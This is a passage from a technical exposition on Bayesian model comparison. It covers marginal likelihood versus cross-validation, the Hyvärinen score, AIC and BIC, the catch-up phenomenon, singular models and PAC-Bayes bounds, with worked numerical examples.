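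Set $\rho=1$, so that the analyst is certain of the first value from the start and $\rho'=1$ too. The condition becomes $g(a_0+b_0)=g(a_0)\,g(b_0)$, and the only continuous decreasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, $g(\ell)=\exp(-\lambda\ell)$. It remains to find $\lambda$. Putting this $g$ and the formula for $\rho'$ back into the condition, and cancelling what appears on both sides, leaves

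$$e^{-\lambda a_1-wa_0}\left(e^{-\lambda b_0}-e^{-\lambda b_1}\right)=e^{-\lambda a_0-wa_1}\left(e^{-\lambda b_0}-e^{-\lambda b_1}\right).$$

This must hold for all losses, so either $\lambda=0$, which gives every forecast the same score, or $\lambda=w$. Conversely, $\exp(-w\ell)$ works for any number of observations and parameters, because each one-step score is again a ratio whose numerator cancels the next denominator. For ordinary Bayes, the coherent total is the log marginal likelihood, whether or not the model is true.

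The uniqueness result holds only among scores of the form $\log\int g(\ell)$, and independence from order is not a decisive reason to choose a score. An analyst can make any total independent of order by averaging over orders, though a coherent score makes this unnecessary because every order gives the same total. Fong and Holmes note in their supplement that the sum of leave-p-out scores still exists for other scores and other updates, and can be estimated by sampling splits. The score they recommend, which drops the predictions made from little training data, is coherent only once the training set is fixed.

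Coherence also does not make the log score right for a particular prediction task. Someone who only has to call heads or tails does equally well with a forecast of 51% or 99% heads, but the log scores of those forecasts differ greatly. Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"*, show that essentially every decision problem has its own proper scoring rule, which is the loss from acting optimally on the forecast. They advise anyone who takes a specified decision problem seriously to use that rule.

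### Inputs, dates and groups

In regression the analyst predicts outcomes from inputs, such as blood pressure from age. The outcomes alone are not exchangeable, because each depends on its input, but the identity still holds for the outcomes given the inputs if each outcome keeps its own input and the prior stays fixed. The second condition is easy to break. In Fong and Holmes's diabetes example, the prior's variance depends on the inputs of all 332 people. The identity holds if the analyst keeps that prior for every training set, but not if the analyst recomputes it from each one, because the model then differs between folds.

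For time series, the identity can hold even when it includes terms that are irrelevant to forecasting. The chain rule in date order writes the log marginal likelihood as a sum of log scores for one-step forecasts. If each value keeps its date, averaging over all orders gives the same total, but most of the terms predict the past partly from the future. If the analyst drops the dates and feeds shuffled values to the model as though they had arrived in that order, the total changes with the order and the identity fails.

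*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) simulates 2,000 points in which each underlying value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise of variance 1. The task is to forecast one to ten steps ahead. Leave-one-out does not measure performance on this task because it predicts each point using the neighbours on both sides. If the parameters are known and the small measurement error is ignored, the variance is 1 for a one-step forecast, about 4.6 for a ten-step forecast, and only $1/(1+0.9^2)\approx0.55$ for leave-one-out. The expected log score for leave-one-out is therefore higher than for the one-step forecast by about 0.30 per point, and higher than for the ten-step forecast by about 1.06.

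*Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) likewise calls leave-one-out overly optimistic for forecasting. Leave-future-out validation trains only on the past. If one-step log scores are summed in date order after an initial training period, the total is exactly the log marginal likelihood of the later data conditional on the initial data. No such identity holds for forecasts further ahead. Exact leave-future-out validation requires many refits, so the paper introduces an approximation.

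When data are grouped, the analyst must decide what counts as a point. Suppose each school has 20 pupils, and scores vary around a known average with variance 1 between schools and 1 within each school. Leaving out one pupil keeps 19 schoolmates in the training set, which is enough to estimate the school's level closely, so the forecast variance is 1.05. Leaving out the whole school raises the forecast variance to 2. The variance of 1.05 applies when predicting another pupil at a known school, and the variance of 2 applies when predicting a pupil at a new school.

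The analyst can split the log marginal likelihood into scores for leaving out pupils or into joint scores for leaving out whole schools. The total is the same either way, so it does not show which split matches the intended use. Groups can also stand in for a forecasting horizon, as in the time-series simulation, but *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* warns that the grouping that works there may not work in other models.

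### Tempered and approximate posteriors

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $w$ other than 1. Analysts do this to make a misspecified model learn more slowly, or to concentrate the posterior more than Bayes's theorem would. Proposition 1 implies that scoring such a posterior with its ordinary predictive probabilities generally gives a total score that depends on the order of the data.

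Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, with equal prior probability, and $w=2$, so each toss counts twice in the update. The table gives the product of the one-step scores for one head and one tail.

| Order | Exact updating | $w=2$, scored by the likelihood | $w=2$, scored by the squared likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, tail | 0.170 | 0.136 | 0.0353 |
| Tail, head | 0.170 | 0.155 | 0.0353 |

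Squaring the likelihood in the score as well makes the orders agree again, as the proposition requires. But the squared scores are not probabilities, because for the first toss they are 0.53 for heads and 0.13 for tails, which do not sum to 1.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Their test sums $\exp(-w\ell)$ over all possible observations and checks whether the sum is the same for every parameter value. Here the sum is 0.50 for the fair coin and 0.82 for the other.

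McAlinn and Takanashi also object to using the coherent total as evidence when the posterior fails this test. Adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data leaves the posterior unchanged but rescales the generalised marginal likelihood. In empirical likelihood, a method that builds a likelihood from the data without a full model, two standard conventions for the loss differ by $n\log n$. For 100 points and $w=1$, that changes the marginal likelihood by a factor of $10^{200}$. The factor cancels if both models follow the same convention, but otherwise it can decide the comparison. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore recommend scoring the successive forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which the added term does not affect. Fong and Holmes recommend the coherent score for other losses too. Their proposition ensures that the score does not depend on the order of the data, but the score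 still depends on the convention chosen for the loss.

Approximate posteriors break the cancellation in another way. If the analyst replaces each posterior with a Gaussian, the score for the second point no longer has the first point's marginal likelihood as its denominator, so the product of the steps is not the model's marginal likelihood, which is a single integral over the prior. In any fixed order the product is still a valid prequential score for the approximate forecaster, but its value will generally depend on the order. The leave-p-out scores can still be computed, but their sum need not match any approximation to that integral.

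### Replacing the log score

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid the marginal likelihood's trouble with vague and improper priors by replacing the log score with the Hyvärinen score. For a forecast density $q$ and an outcome $y$ it is

$$H(y,q)=2\,\frac{d^2}{dy^2}\log q(y)+\left(\frac{d}{dy}\log q(y)\right)^2,$$

and lower is better. Multiplying $q$ by a constant adds a constant to $\log q$, which vanishes on differentiation. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $\{(y-\mu)^2-2\sigma^2\}/\sigma^4$. As the prior becomes vaguer and the first forecast wider, the score of that forecast tends to 0, whereas its log score keeps falling by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the standard deviation.

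Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, tested this on 41 pairs of red kangaroo counts from New South Wales. They compared three models of population change, and the marginal likelihood and the Hyvärinen score both selected the simplest, a random walk. Widening the prior on the growth rate from ±10 to ±100 cut the marginal likelihood of the exponential-growth model by a factor of ten. Its Hyvärinen score changed by no more than the simulation noise.

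The identity does not hold for the Hyvärinen score, because the score of the whole data set differs from the sum of its one-step scores, and that sum depends on the order of the data. Shao and colleagues suggest averaging over random orders in small samples. The order matters less and less as the sample grows.

The joint and sequential versions are equal with the log score, but with other scores they can select different models. Dawid and Musio compare a Gaussian with mean zero against one whose mean is unknown, both with variance 1. When the true mean is zero, the joint version picks the larger model whenever $n$ times the squared sample mean exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time however much data there is. The sequential version favours the smaller model by a margin that grows like $\log n$.

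There are other costs:

- **Smoothness.** The forecast density must have two derivatives. Clara Grazian, Ilaria Masiani and Christian Robert object in *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (2015) that this excludes Laplace-distributed data, whose density has a sharp peak, as well as discrete data. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) and Shao and colleagues offer versions for discrete data.
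- **Scale.** Rescaling the measurements changes the size of the score but not the ranking of the models. A non-linear transformation, such as taking logarithms, can change the ranking too.
- **Outliers.** Dawid and Musio accept that protection against vague priors may conflict with protection against outliers.
- **Noise.** In Shao and colleagues' simulations, estimates of the Hyvärinen score tended to have a larger relative variance than estimates of the log marginal likelihood from the same runs.
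- **Arbitrariness.** Many other scoring rules also ignore the constant, and Dawid and Musio know of no clear theoretical grounds for preferring one of them.

The two scores can also disagree permanently when every model is wrong. Shao and colleagues drew data from a Gaussian with mean 4 and variance 3, then compared a model with a free mean and variance fixed at 1 against a model with a free variance and mean fixed at 0. Per observation, the log Bayes factor favours the first model by about 0.47, and the Hyvärinen score favours the second by about 1.05 on its own scale. The scores disagree because they measure distance from the truth differently, and more data widens both margins. For analysts with vague priors who want to avoid the smoothness requirement, Shao and colleagues mention the summed leave-one-out score as another option, though it is hard to compute for time series.

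## Large-sample theory: what each criterion selects as data accumulate

The identity holds exactly at every sample size, but how much each term contributes as the data grow depends on the shape of the predictive learning curve, which is simple for ordinary statistical models.

### Two penalties from one curve

Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior on the mean is very vague. After $i$ observations, the model's forecast for the next one is a Gaussian centred on the sample mean, with variance $1+1/i$. A forecaster who knew the true mean would score higher by $\tfrac12\log(1+1/i)$ on average, which is close to $1/(2i)$. This gap is the excess loss. Each additional parameter adds about the same amount, so a model with $d$ parameters has an expected excess loss of about $d/(2i)$. This holds for regular models, in which different parameter values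 give different distributions and the data carry information about every parameter.

The log marginal likelihood adds up the whole curve, and the summed leave-one-out score takes the last value $n$ times:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{d}{2i}\approx\frac d2\log n,\qquad\qquad n\times\frac{d}{2n}=\frac d2 .$$

The cost of learning the parameters therefore keeps growing in the marginal likelihood and stays constant in LOO.

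Both amounts are shortfalls from the best parameter value, which nobody knows. The fitted value has a higher likelihood on the observed data than the best value does, by $d/2$ in log terms on average, because the fit follows the noise. Measured from the maximised log-likelihood $\log\hat L$, the LOO penalty is therefore $d/2+d/2=d$. The same extra $d/2$ does not grow with $n$, so it drops out of the leading term for the marginal likelihood. These are the two classical criteria, Hirotugu Akaike's AIC (1973) and Gideon Schwarz's BIC (1978), usually printed after multiplication by −2:

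$$\text{AIC: }\log\hat L-d,\qquad\qquad\text{BIC: }\log\hat L-\frac d2\log n .$$

In the example of 100 tosses with 50 heads, the fitted coin is exactly fair, so the two models have the same $\log\hat L$ and only the penalties differ. AIC puts the fair coin ahead by 1, and the exact LOO difference is 0.995. BIC puts it ahead by 2.30, and the exact log Bayes factor is 2.08. The 0.22 gap comes from constant terms that BIC omits. These terms depend on the prior, so widening the prior changes the marginal likelihood but not BIC.

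The link between LOO and AIC goes back to Stone's (1977) *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, which uses maximum-likelihood forecasts and no prior. Removing one point shifts the estimate slightly, which lowers the log predictive density of that point, and Stone's expansion adds up these losses. Their total, the penalty, equals the number of parameters if the model is true but can differ if it is false. For a Gaussian model with variance fixed at 1, fitted to data with variance 3, the formula gives a penalty of 3 for the single parameter, the mean.

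### The chance of keeping a useless parameter

Suppose the simpler of two models is true and the larger one adds a single useless parameter. Fitting that parameter still raises the log-likelihood, and twice the rise follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC and LOO keep the parameter when this quantity exceeds 2, which happens 16% of the time at any large sample size. BIC keeps it when the quantity exceeds $\log n$, which happens 3% of the time at $n=100$, 0.9% at $n=1{,}000$ and 0.02% at a million.

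A criterion is consistent if its probability of choosing the true model tends to 1 as the sample grows. BIC and the Bayes factor usually have this property, while AIC and LOO lack it. The gap can widen with the number of candidate parameters. With ten independent useless parameters, each judged separately, LOO keeps at least one 82% of the time, compared with 28% for BIC at $n=100$.

But BIC misses small real effects more often than LOO does. If the extra parameter shifts the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the larger model predicts better, on average, once $n$ exceeds 100. At $n=400$, LOO selects the larger model about 72% of the time and BIC about 33%.

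### How much data to hold out

In *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993), Jun Shao proved that LOO is inconsistent for linear models and that leave-$p$-out is consistent if $p/n$ tends to 1. This means holding out nearly all of the data, whereas the usual practice is to train on most of it.

The Gaussian mean shows where the condition comes from. Let $m=n-p$ be the size of the training set. Averaging over all splits, leave-p-out keeps the useless parameter when the chi-squared quantity exceeds about

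$$1+\frac nm .$$

When the training-set size $m$ is close to $n$, the threshold is 2, as for LOO. Any fixed training proportion gives a fixed threshold, so the chance of error stays fixed however much data arrive. The threshold grows without limit only if the training set's share of the data shrinks to zero. The training set must also keep growing in size, or the method could miss parameters that matter. At $n=100$, holding out 72 points gives nearly the same threshold as BIC.

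The same calculation applies to the cumulative cross-validation score, whose threshold is $1+\log(n/m)/(1-m/n)$, with $m$ now the smallest training set in the sum.

| Method | Threshold | Chance of keeping a useless parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 16% |
| Cumulative score, $P=n/2$ | 2.39 | 12% |
| Leave half out | 3 | 8% |
| Cumulative score, $P=0.9n$ | 3.56 | 6% |
| BIC at $n=100$ | 4.61 | 3% |
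| Leave 90% out | 11 | 0.1% |

The cumulative score is still inconsistent at $P=0.9n$, the top of the range that Fong and Holmes recommend, though less so than LOO. Dropping the early predictions removes most of the $\log n$ term that makes the marginal likelihood consistent.

A drawback of leaving out 90% of the data is that it measures how well a model predicts after training on only a tenth of the data. Zhang (1993), in *Model Selection Via Multifold Cross Validation*, showed that leave-p-out in linear regression is asymptotically equivalent to the final prediction error, another classical criterion that penalizes each parameter.

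Shao's condition is for choosing between correct models of fixed size, where the difference in predictive accuracy is as small as the noise. Yang finds that in nonparametric regression, which estimates a curve without fixing the number of parameters in advance, the training and test sets can instead be of similar size if at least one of the competing methods learns at the slower nonparametric rate. In some of these cases, the training set can be much larger than the test set.

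### Data that always fit the law

Gronau and Wagenmakers based their criticism of LOO on an example in which all $n$ trials succeed, exactly as the simple model predicts. That model is a general law that every trial succeeds, so the success probability $\theta$ is 1. The rival model gives $\theta$ a uniform prior.

The law gives the data probability 1 and the rival gives them $1/(n+1)$, so the log Bayes factor for the law is $\log(n+1)$. For LOO, the rival predicts each success from the $n-1$ others with probability $n/(n+1)$. The summed difference is

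$$n\log\left(1+\frac1n\right),$$

which rises towards 1 and never exceeds it. The table also shows the probability of the law starting from even odds, and the weight that LOO gives the law if one converts summed scores into weights in the same way.

| Successes | Log Bayes factor | Summed LOO difference | Posterior probability of the law | LOO weight of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
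| 10 | 2.40 | 0.95 | 0.917 | 0.722 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.730 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 0.9999 | 0.731 |

As data accumulate, the rival model's forecasts approach those of the law at the rate $1/n$. LOO multiplies this gap by $n$, so its support for the law does not keep growing.

The limit also depends on the prior. Gronau and Wagenmakers show that for a Beta$(a,b)$ prior, the summed difference tends to $b$. A Beta(1, 5) prior, which expects mostly failures, gives a limit of 5. Under Jeffreys's prior, with $a=b=0.5$, the difference falls towards 0.5, so each further success reduces the support for the law. These results undercut the common belief that LOO hardly depends on the prior in large samples.

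Vehtari and colleagues reply that the two hypotheses stop being distinct. After many successes the rival model's estimate of $\theta$ is close to 1, so they see little difference between reporting that the law is best and reporting the larger model with that estimate. In their view, the prior affects only how fast the two models converge. They also object to the weights and recommend stacking, which mixes the models' forecasts in the proportions that give the mixture the best LOO score. Since the law predicts every left-out success better than its rival does, stacking gives the law a weight of 1 at any sample size and under any prior.

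*Rejoinder* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2019) divides the possible values of $\theta$ into three models: below ¼, from ¼ to ¾, and above ¾. With 10 successes in 20 trials, the middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99, but stacking gives it a weight of zero and gives half to each of the outer models. Leaving out a success leaves 9 successes in 19 trials, so the middle model gives the left-out success a probability of 0.479, and by symmetry it gives each left-out failure the same probability. An equal mix of the outer models gives each left-out point 0.498. The mixture predicts well, but its weights don't show which model is plausible.

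Stacking can also forecast badly in the example of the law. If the true rate is 0.999, 100 trials will all succeed about 90% of the time, and stacking will then forecast further successes with certainty. The first failure incurs an infinite log loss. The uniform-prior model would give that failure a probability of 1/102, and averaging the two models by posterior probability would give it about 1 in 10,000. Vehtari and colleagues concede that LOO is biased when the truth lies very close to such an edge case, because it treats the observed data as typical of future data.

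Redefining the hypotheses so that they do not overlap removes the inconsistency. In another commentary, Shiffrin and Chandramouli did this by making the null an interval instead of a point. For example, one hypothesis could be that the success probability is above 0.99 and the other that it is at most 0.99. If every trial succeeds, the second hypothesis's log score falls by at least 0.01 per trial, so the LOO difference passes 100 after 10,000 trials. Gronau and Wagenmakers accept the result but want to keep point hypotheses, such as the claim that a guesser without extrasensory perception is right exactly half the time.

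The summed LOO difference is a poor measure of evidence when testing the point hypothesis $\theta=1$, because it is almost the same after 100 confirmations as after a million.

### The catch-up phenomenon

The marginal likelihood has the opposite fault when the larger model is better but needs more data to estimate. Suppose the larger model has 10 more parameters than the simple one and, at its best parameter values, scores 0.05 higher per observation. After $i$ observations, having to estimate the extra parameters lowers its score by $10/(2i)=5/i$ per forecast. This loss falls to 0.05 at $i=100$, and from then on the larger model predicts better. LOO begins to favour it at about that point, on average.

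The Bayes factor still includes the richer model's earlier losses. At $n=100$ the richer model's log marginal likelihood is lower by about $5\log100-5\approx18$. To leading order, the two models are level when $0.05\,n=5\log n$, at about $n=650$. Between these sample sizes, a span of about 550 observations, the marginal likelihood favours the model that predicts worse. This estimate leaves out the constants set by the prior. A prior ten times wider on each extra parameter would move the crossing to about $n=1{,}170$.

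van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, named this the catch-up phenomenon and demonstrated it on the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. Their two models predict each character of the novel from the previous one or from the previous two. The one-character model predicts better for roughly the first 100,000 characters and builds a lead of about 40,000 bits. The two-character model is better from there on, but its total catches up only at about 310,000 characters.

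The Bayesian model average has the same problem. It mixes the models' forecasts by their posterior probabilities, so it behaves like the one-character model until the totals cross. It is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single model (within 1 bit if two models start with equal probability), but that is a weak standard when the best model changes with the sample size.

Their remedy is to put the prior on sequences of models, such as "use the simple model for the first 100 observations and the richer one afterwards". The switch distribution averages over all such sequences, with any number of switch points, and Bayes's theorem updates their weights. The selected model is the one with the highest posterior probability of being in use for the next observation. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of observations times the number of models.

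Under one prior they suggest, a switch at observation $t$ has prior probability $1/(t(t+1))$. In the novel, a switch at character 100,000 adds about 33 bits to the code length and saves 40,000. In the example with 10 extra parameters, a switch at $n=100$ adds a penalty of 9.2 nats, which the richer model makes up for by about $n=430$, ignoring smaller penalties for the number of switches and the choice of model.

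van Erven and colleagues prove that selection by the switch distribution is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for the Bayes factor. They also prove that, when it estimates a density by histograms, its predictions improve at the best possible worst-case rate. Bayes factors and BIC can miss that rate by a factor of $\log n$, whereas AIC and LOO often attain it. Their proofs for regression cover only special cases.

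Yang proved in 2005 that in some linear regressions no method can be both consistent and optimal in the worst case, which seems to rule out such a combination. But Van Erven and colleagues measure optimality differently. They fix the true distribution and add up the losses over all sample sizes, whereas Yang lets the worst case change with each sample size. Van Erven and colleagues suspect that this difference is why the two results can coexist, but they have no proof. They also leave open whether choosing a single model by switching, instead of averaging, attains the best rate, and how to handle very large collections of candidates, such as every subset of a long list of variables.

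Some Bayesians object to the whole approach. Anyone who believed the models and priors would assign a probability of at most $2^{-40{,}000}$ to gaining 40,000 bits by switching. That gain occurred, so the models or priors must be wrong, and these Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues to find better ones. Van Erven and colleagues answer that people have to work with wrong models all the time, and that correct priors may be impossible to obtain.

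### When every candidate is wrong

If none of the models is true and one is closer to the truth by a fixed amount $g$ per observation, its lead in log-likelihood grows like $gn$, which eventually exceeds both $d$ and $(d/2)\log n$. The marginal likelihood and LOO then choose the same model, the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected shortfall in log score relative to the true distribution.

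The closest model may be much more complicated than one that is nearly as close. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (Choi, Spencer and Miller, 2026) shows this with the speeds of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster. They model the speeds as a mixture of Gaussians and estimate the number of components from subsets of 40 to 4,000 galaxies. AIC, BIC and the Bayesian posterior all shift toward more components as the subset grows. BIC's consistency does not prevent this, since no finite mixture is the true model.

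Choi and colleagues suggest choosing the simplest model within a tolerance of the closest one. They treat the log-likelihood of each observation under each model as data, estimate the average for every model, and use the uncertainty in those averages to judge which models fall within the tolerance. To make the tolerance interpretable, they adapt an idea that Pescador-Barrios and others published in 2025 and add a deliberately uninformative model as a baseline. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, a model qualifies if it achieves at least 95% of the possible improvement over the baseline. The analyst must still choose the tolerance, and they recommend reporting results for a range of values.

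### Singular models

Neural networks, mixtures and many models with hidden variables are singular, which means that many parameter settings can give the same distribution. For example, if $x$ has no effect in the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$, every setting with $a=0$ or $b=0$ is correct.

The chain rule still links the two criteria. The free energy $F_n=-\log p(y_{1:n})$ is the negative log marginal likelihood. The loss on the next point is exactly $F_{n+1}-F_n$, so the expected loss is the increase in expected free energy. In singular models, Sumio Watanabe's theory replaces $d/2$ with the real log canonical threshold $\lambda$. This number sets how fast the prior probability of nearly optimal parameters shrinks, since the share of the prior whose loss is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best falls roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The leading penalty in the log marginal likelihood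 is $\lambda\log n$, and the expected excess loss is its slope in $n$, $\lambda/n$.

For a regular model, $\lambda=d/2$. The regression above has two parameters but $\lambda=1/2$, so BIC's penalty is about twice as large as it should be. The theory also fits the all-successes example, where the true value $\theta=1$ lies at the edge of the range. There, a Beta$(a,b)$ prior gives $\lambda=b$, which is the limit that Gronau and Wagenmakers found for LOO.

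Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proves that LOO agrees in large samples with WAIC, a criterion that needs only one posterior. WAIC is the log score of the posterior predictive on the training data minus a penalty, which is the variance of each point's log-likelihood across the posterior, summed over the points. The two scores differ by order $1/n^2$ per point, for regular and singular models. The result assumes the exact posterior, and the theory's conditions may fail when the model is both singular and misspecified. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* recommends WAIC as a complement to LOO for large data sets because WAIC is easy to compute.

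Watanabe also proves that the excess loss estimated by LOO and the true excess loss add up to about $2\lambda/n$, a constant for a given sample size, so when one is smaller than average, the other is larger. In the Gaussian example, a sample mean far from the truth predicts new data badly, but the observed points all share the same displacement and predict one another well. The 16% of samples in which LOO wrongly keeps a useless parameter are therefore the ones where its estimate is furthest from zero. In those samples the parameter adds, on average, 3.6 times as much loss on new data as it does across all samples.

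### More parameters than observations

All of these results let $n$ grow while the model stays the same. A model with more parameters than observations can often fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways, and adding parameters beyond the point where it first fits exactly may reduce test error again. In that case, a penalty proportional to $d$ rises while test error falls. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, note that BIC poorly approximates the marginal likelihood in such models, and that WAIC and its counterpart for the marginal likelihood, WBIC, also rely on having much data and a small model.

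The identity itself is exact and survives, and in linear regression one can work out the marginal likelihood directly. Let $X$ be the table of inputs, with one row per observation, and let the $d>n$ coefficients have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\tau$. As the noise goes to zero, the outcomes follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\tau XX^\top$. Choosing the $\tau$ that maximises the marginal likelihood and multiplying its negative log by $2/n$ gives, up to a constant,

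$$2\log\lVert\theta^*\rVert+\frac1n\log\det(XX^\top)-\log n,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the smallest set of coefficients that fits the data exactly. Lower is better. This is the interpolating information criterion, which Hodgkinson and others introduced in 2023. The number of parameters does not appear on its own. The first term grows if an exact fit needs large coefficients, and the second depends on the geometry of the inputs, which Hu and Hodgkinson interpret as sharpness, or how much the fit suffers from small changes to the parameters.

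Hu and Hodgkinson extend the criterion to other penalties on the coefficients, including the lasso, which sets many of them to zero. In their experiments with polynomials and random Fourier features (randomly chosen waves used as inputs) on real data sets, the two terms help separate exact fits that predict well from those that predict poorly. These models are linear, so the experiments do not test the criterion on neural networks. Hu and Hodgkinson also relate the criterion to test error through a PAC-Bayes upper bound, which does not require $n$ to be large compared with $d$.

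## Generalisation bounds that depend on the marginal likelihood

The PAC-Bayes bound that Hu and Hodgkinson apply to exact fits is one of a family of guarantees about performance on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". These guarantees hold at any sample size and do not require the true model to be among the candidates, but they assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, which rules out most time series. Some of these bounds depend on the data only through the marginal likelihood.

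### A guarantee for a random draw

The true loss $L(\theta)$ of a parameter setting $\theta$ is its average loss on new data, and the training loss $\hat L(\theta)$ is its average loss on the $n$ training points. If an analyst picks $\theta$ because it fits the training data well, $\hat L(\theta)$ is not a reliable estimate of $L(\theta)$, since the same data were used to make the choice. In PAC-Bayes theory, the analyst fixes a prior $p$ before seeing the data. After seeing the data, the analyst may choose any distribution $q$ over the parameters, and predicts by drawing one $\theta$ from $q$. This $q$ is called a posterior, even when it is not the one given by Bayes's theorem.

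The cost of choosing $q$ after seeing the data is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero if $q$ equals the prior and grows as $q$ concentrates on a smaller part of it. David McAllester's bound of 1999, for losses between 0 and 1, is

$$\mathbb E_{q}L(\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{q}\hat L(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\log(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}} .$$

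The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random training set, for every $q$ at once. With 10,000 points and $\delta=0.05$, a KL divergence of 100 adds 0.076 to the training loss. A KL divergence of 10,000 adds 0.71, so even for a classifier with no training errors, the bound on the error rate is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing between two labels at random.

### The marginal likelihood as fit minus divergence

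Bayes's theorem says that the log of the posterior over the prior at any $\theta$ equals $\log p(D\mid\theta)-\log p(D)$. Averaging over the posterior and rearranging gives

$$\log p(D)=\mathbb E_{\text{posterior}}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

For head, head, tail and the uniform prior, the expected log-likelihood is −2.25 and the divergence is 0.235. Subtracting the second from the first gives −2.485, or $\log(1/12)$, as before.

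Lotfi and colleagues compare the marginal likelihood with McAllester's bound. Both combine the training loss of a random posterior draw with a penalty for moving away from the prior, and they differ only in the form of that penalty. With a KL divergence of 100 and 10,000 points, the penalty per observation is 0.010 in the marginal likelihood and 0.076 in the bound.

For a general $q$, the expected negative log-likelihood plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ equals $-\log p(D)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})$. The Bayesian posterior therefore minimises that sum, and the minimum is the negative log marginal likelihood. McAllester's bound puts the KL term under a square root, which changes the trade-off between fit and KL. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the Bayesian posterior typically does not minimise another standard PAC-Bayes bound,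 although that bound still holds for the posterior.

### A bound that falls as the marginal likelihood rises

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, looked for bounds that the Bayesian posterior does minimise. One of them comes from a short argument. For any function $\phi(\theta)$ and any $q$,

$$\mathbb E_q\,\phi\le \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\log\mathbb E_p\,e^{\phi}.$$

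Take $\phi=n(L-\hat L)$, the amount by which the training data flatter a parameter setting. The prior does not depend on the data, so probability theory limits the expected size of $\mathbb E_p\,e^{\phi}$, and Markov's inequality says that its actual value exceeds $1/\delta$ times that expectation with probability at most $\delta$. If the loss always lies between $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$\mathbb E_qL\le\mathbb E_q\hat L+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{(b-a)^2}{2}.$$

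If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $q$ is the Bayesian posterior, the right-hand side of the bound becomes $-\frac1n\log p(D) + \frac1n\log(1/\delta)$ plus a constant. By the chain rule, $-\frac1n\log p(D)$ is the model's average loss over the whole learning curve, as it predicts each data point from the ones before it.

The constant can swamp everything else. In one experiment, Germain and colleagues capped the loss at 4, and this version gave values between 5.8 and 6.4. Starting instead from a theorem by Olivier Catoni, they obtained the sharper result

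$$\mathbb E_{\text{posterior}}L\;\le\;a+\frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\Big[1-e^{a}\big(p(D)\,\delta\big)^{1/n}\Big].$$

The marginal likelihood is the only term that depends on the data, and the bound falls as it rises.

Suppose a classifier for two labels always gives each label a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Then $a=0.105$ and $b=2.303$. The table shows the bound with $\delta=0.05$. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so a useful bound has to be lower than that.

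| Log marginal likelihood per observation | $n=10$ | $n=100$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| −0.35 | 1.14 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| −0.50 | 1.34 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| −0.69 | 1.56 | 1.24 | 1.20 |

Only three entries in the table beat a model that always predicts 50%, which has a true loss of 0.69. The last row gives the bound for that model. It never drops below 1.20, and more data do not close the gap. The bound also depends heavily on the range of the loss. If the classifier may predict probabilities as low as 0.001, the best entry rises from 0.33 to 1.25, although the marginal likelihood is the same. The bound is infinite if the loss has no upper limit, as with the log-loss of an ordinary Gaussian regression.

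Germain and colleagues therefore proved a version for sub-gamma losses, whose large values are rare enough. They tried it on linear regression with 20 inputs and between 10 and a million observations. It was tighter than the two bounds for capped losses that they plotted, but it stayed about 0.14 from the true loss. A bound with $\sqrt n$ in place of $n$ converges to the true loss, but it gave good guarantees only above about 100,000 observations, and the Bayesian posterior does not minimise it. The constants in the sub-gamma bound depend on the true coefficients and the noise level, which an analyst with real data would not know.

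They also repeated a textbook example, fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The marginal likelihood was highest for the cubic. The training loss fell sharply from degree 2 to 3 and only slightly after that, while the KL divergence kept growing. On 1,000 test points, the loss tended to rise beyond degree 4, so the cubic, which had the best bound, was also a good choice in this example.

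### Why the best bound need not pick the best model

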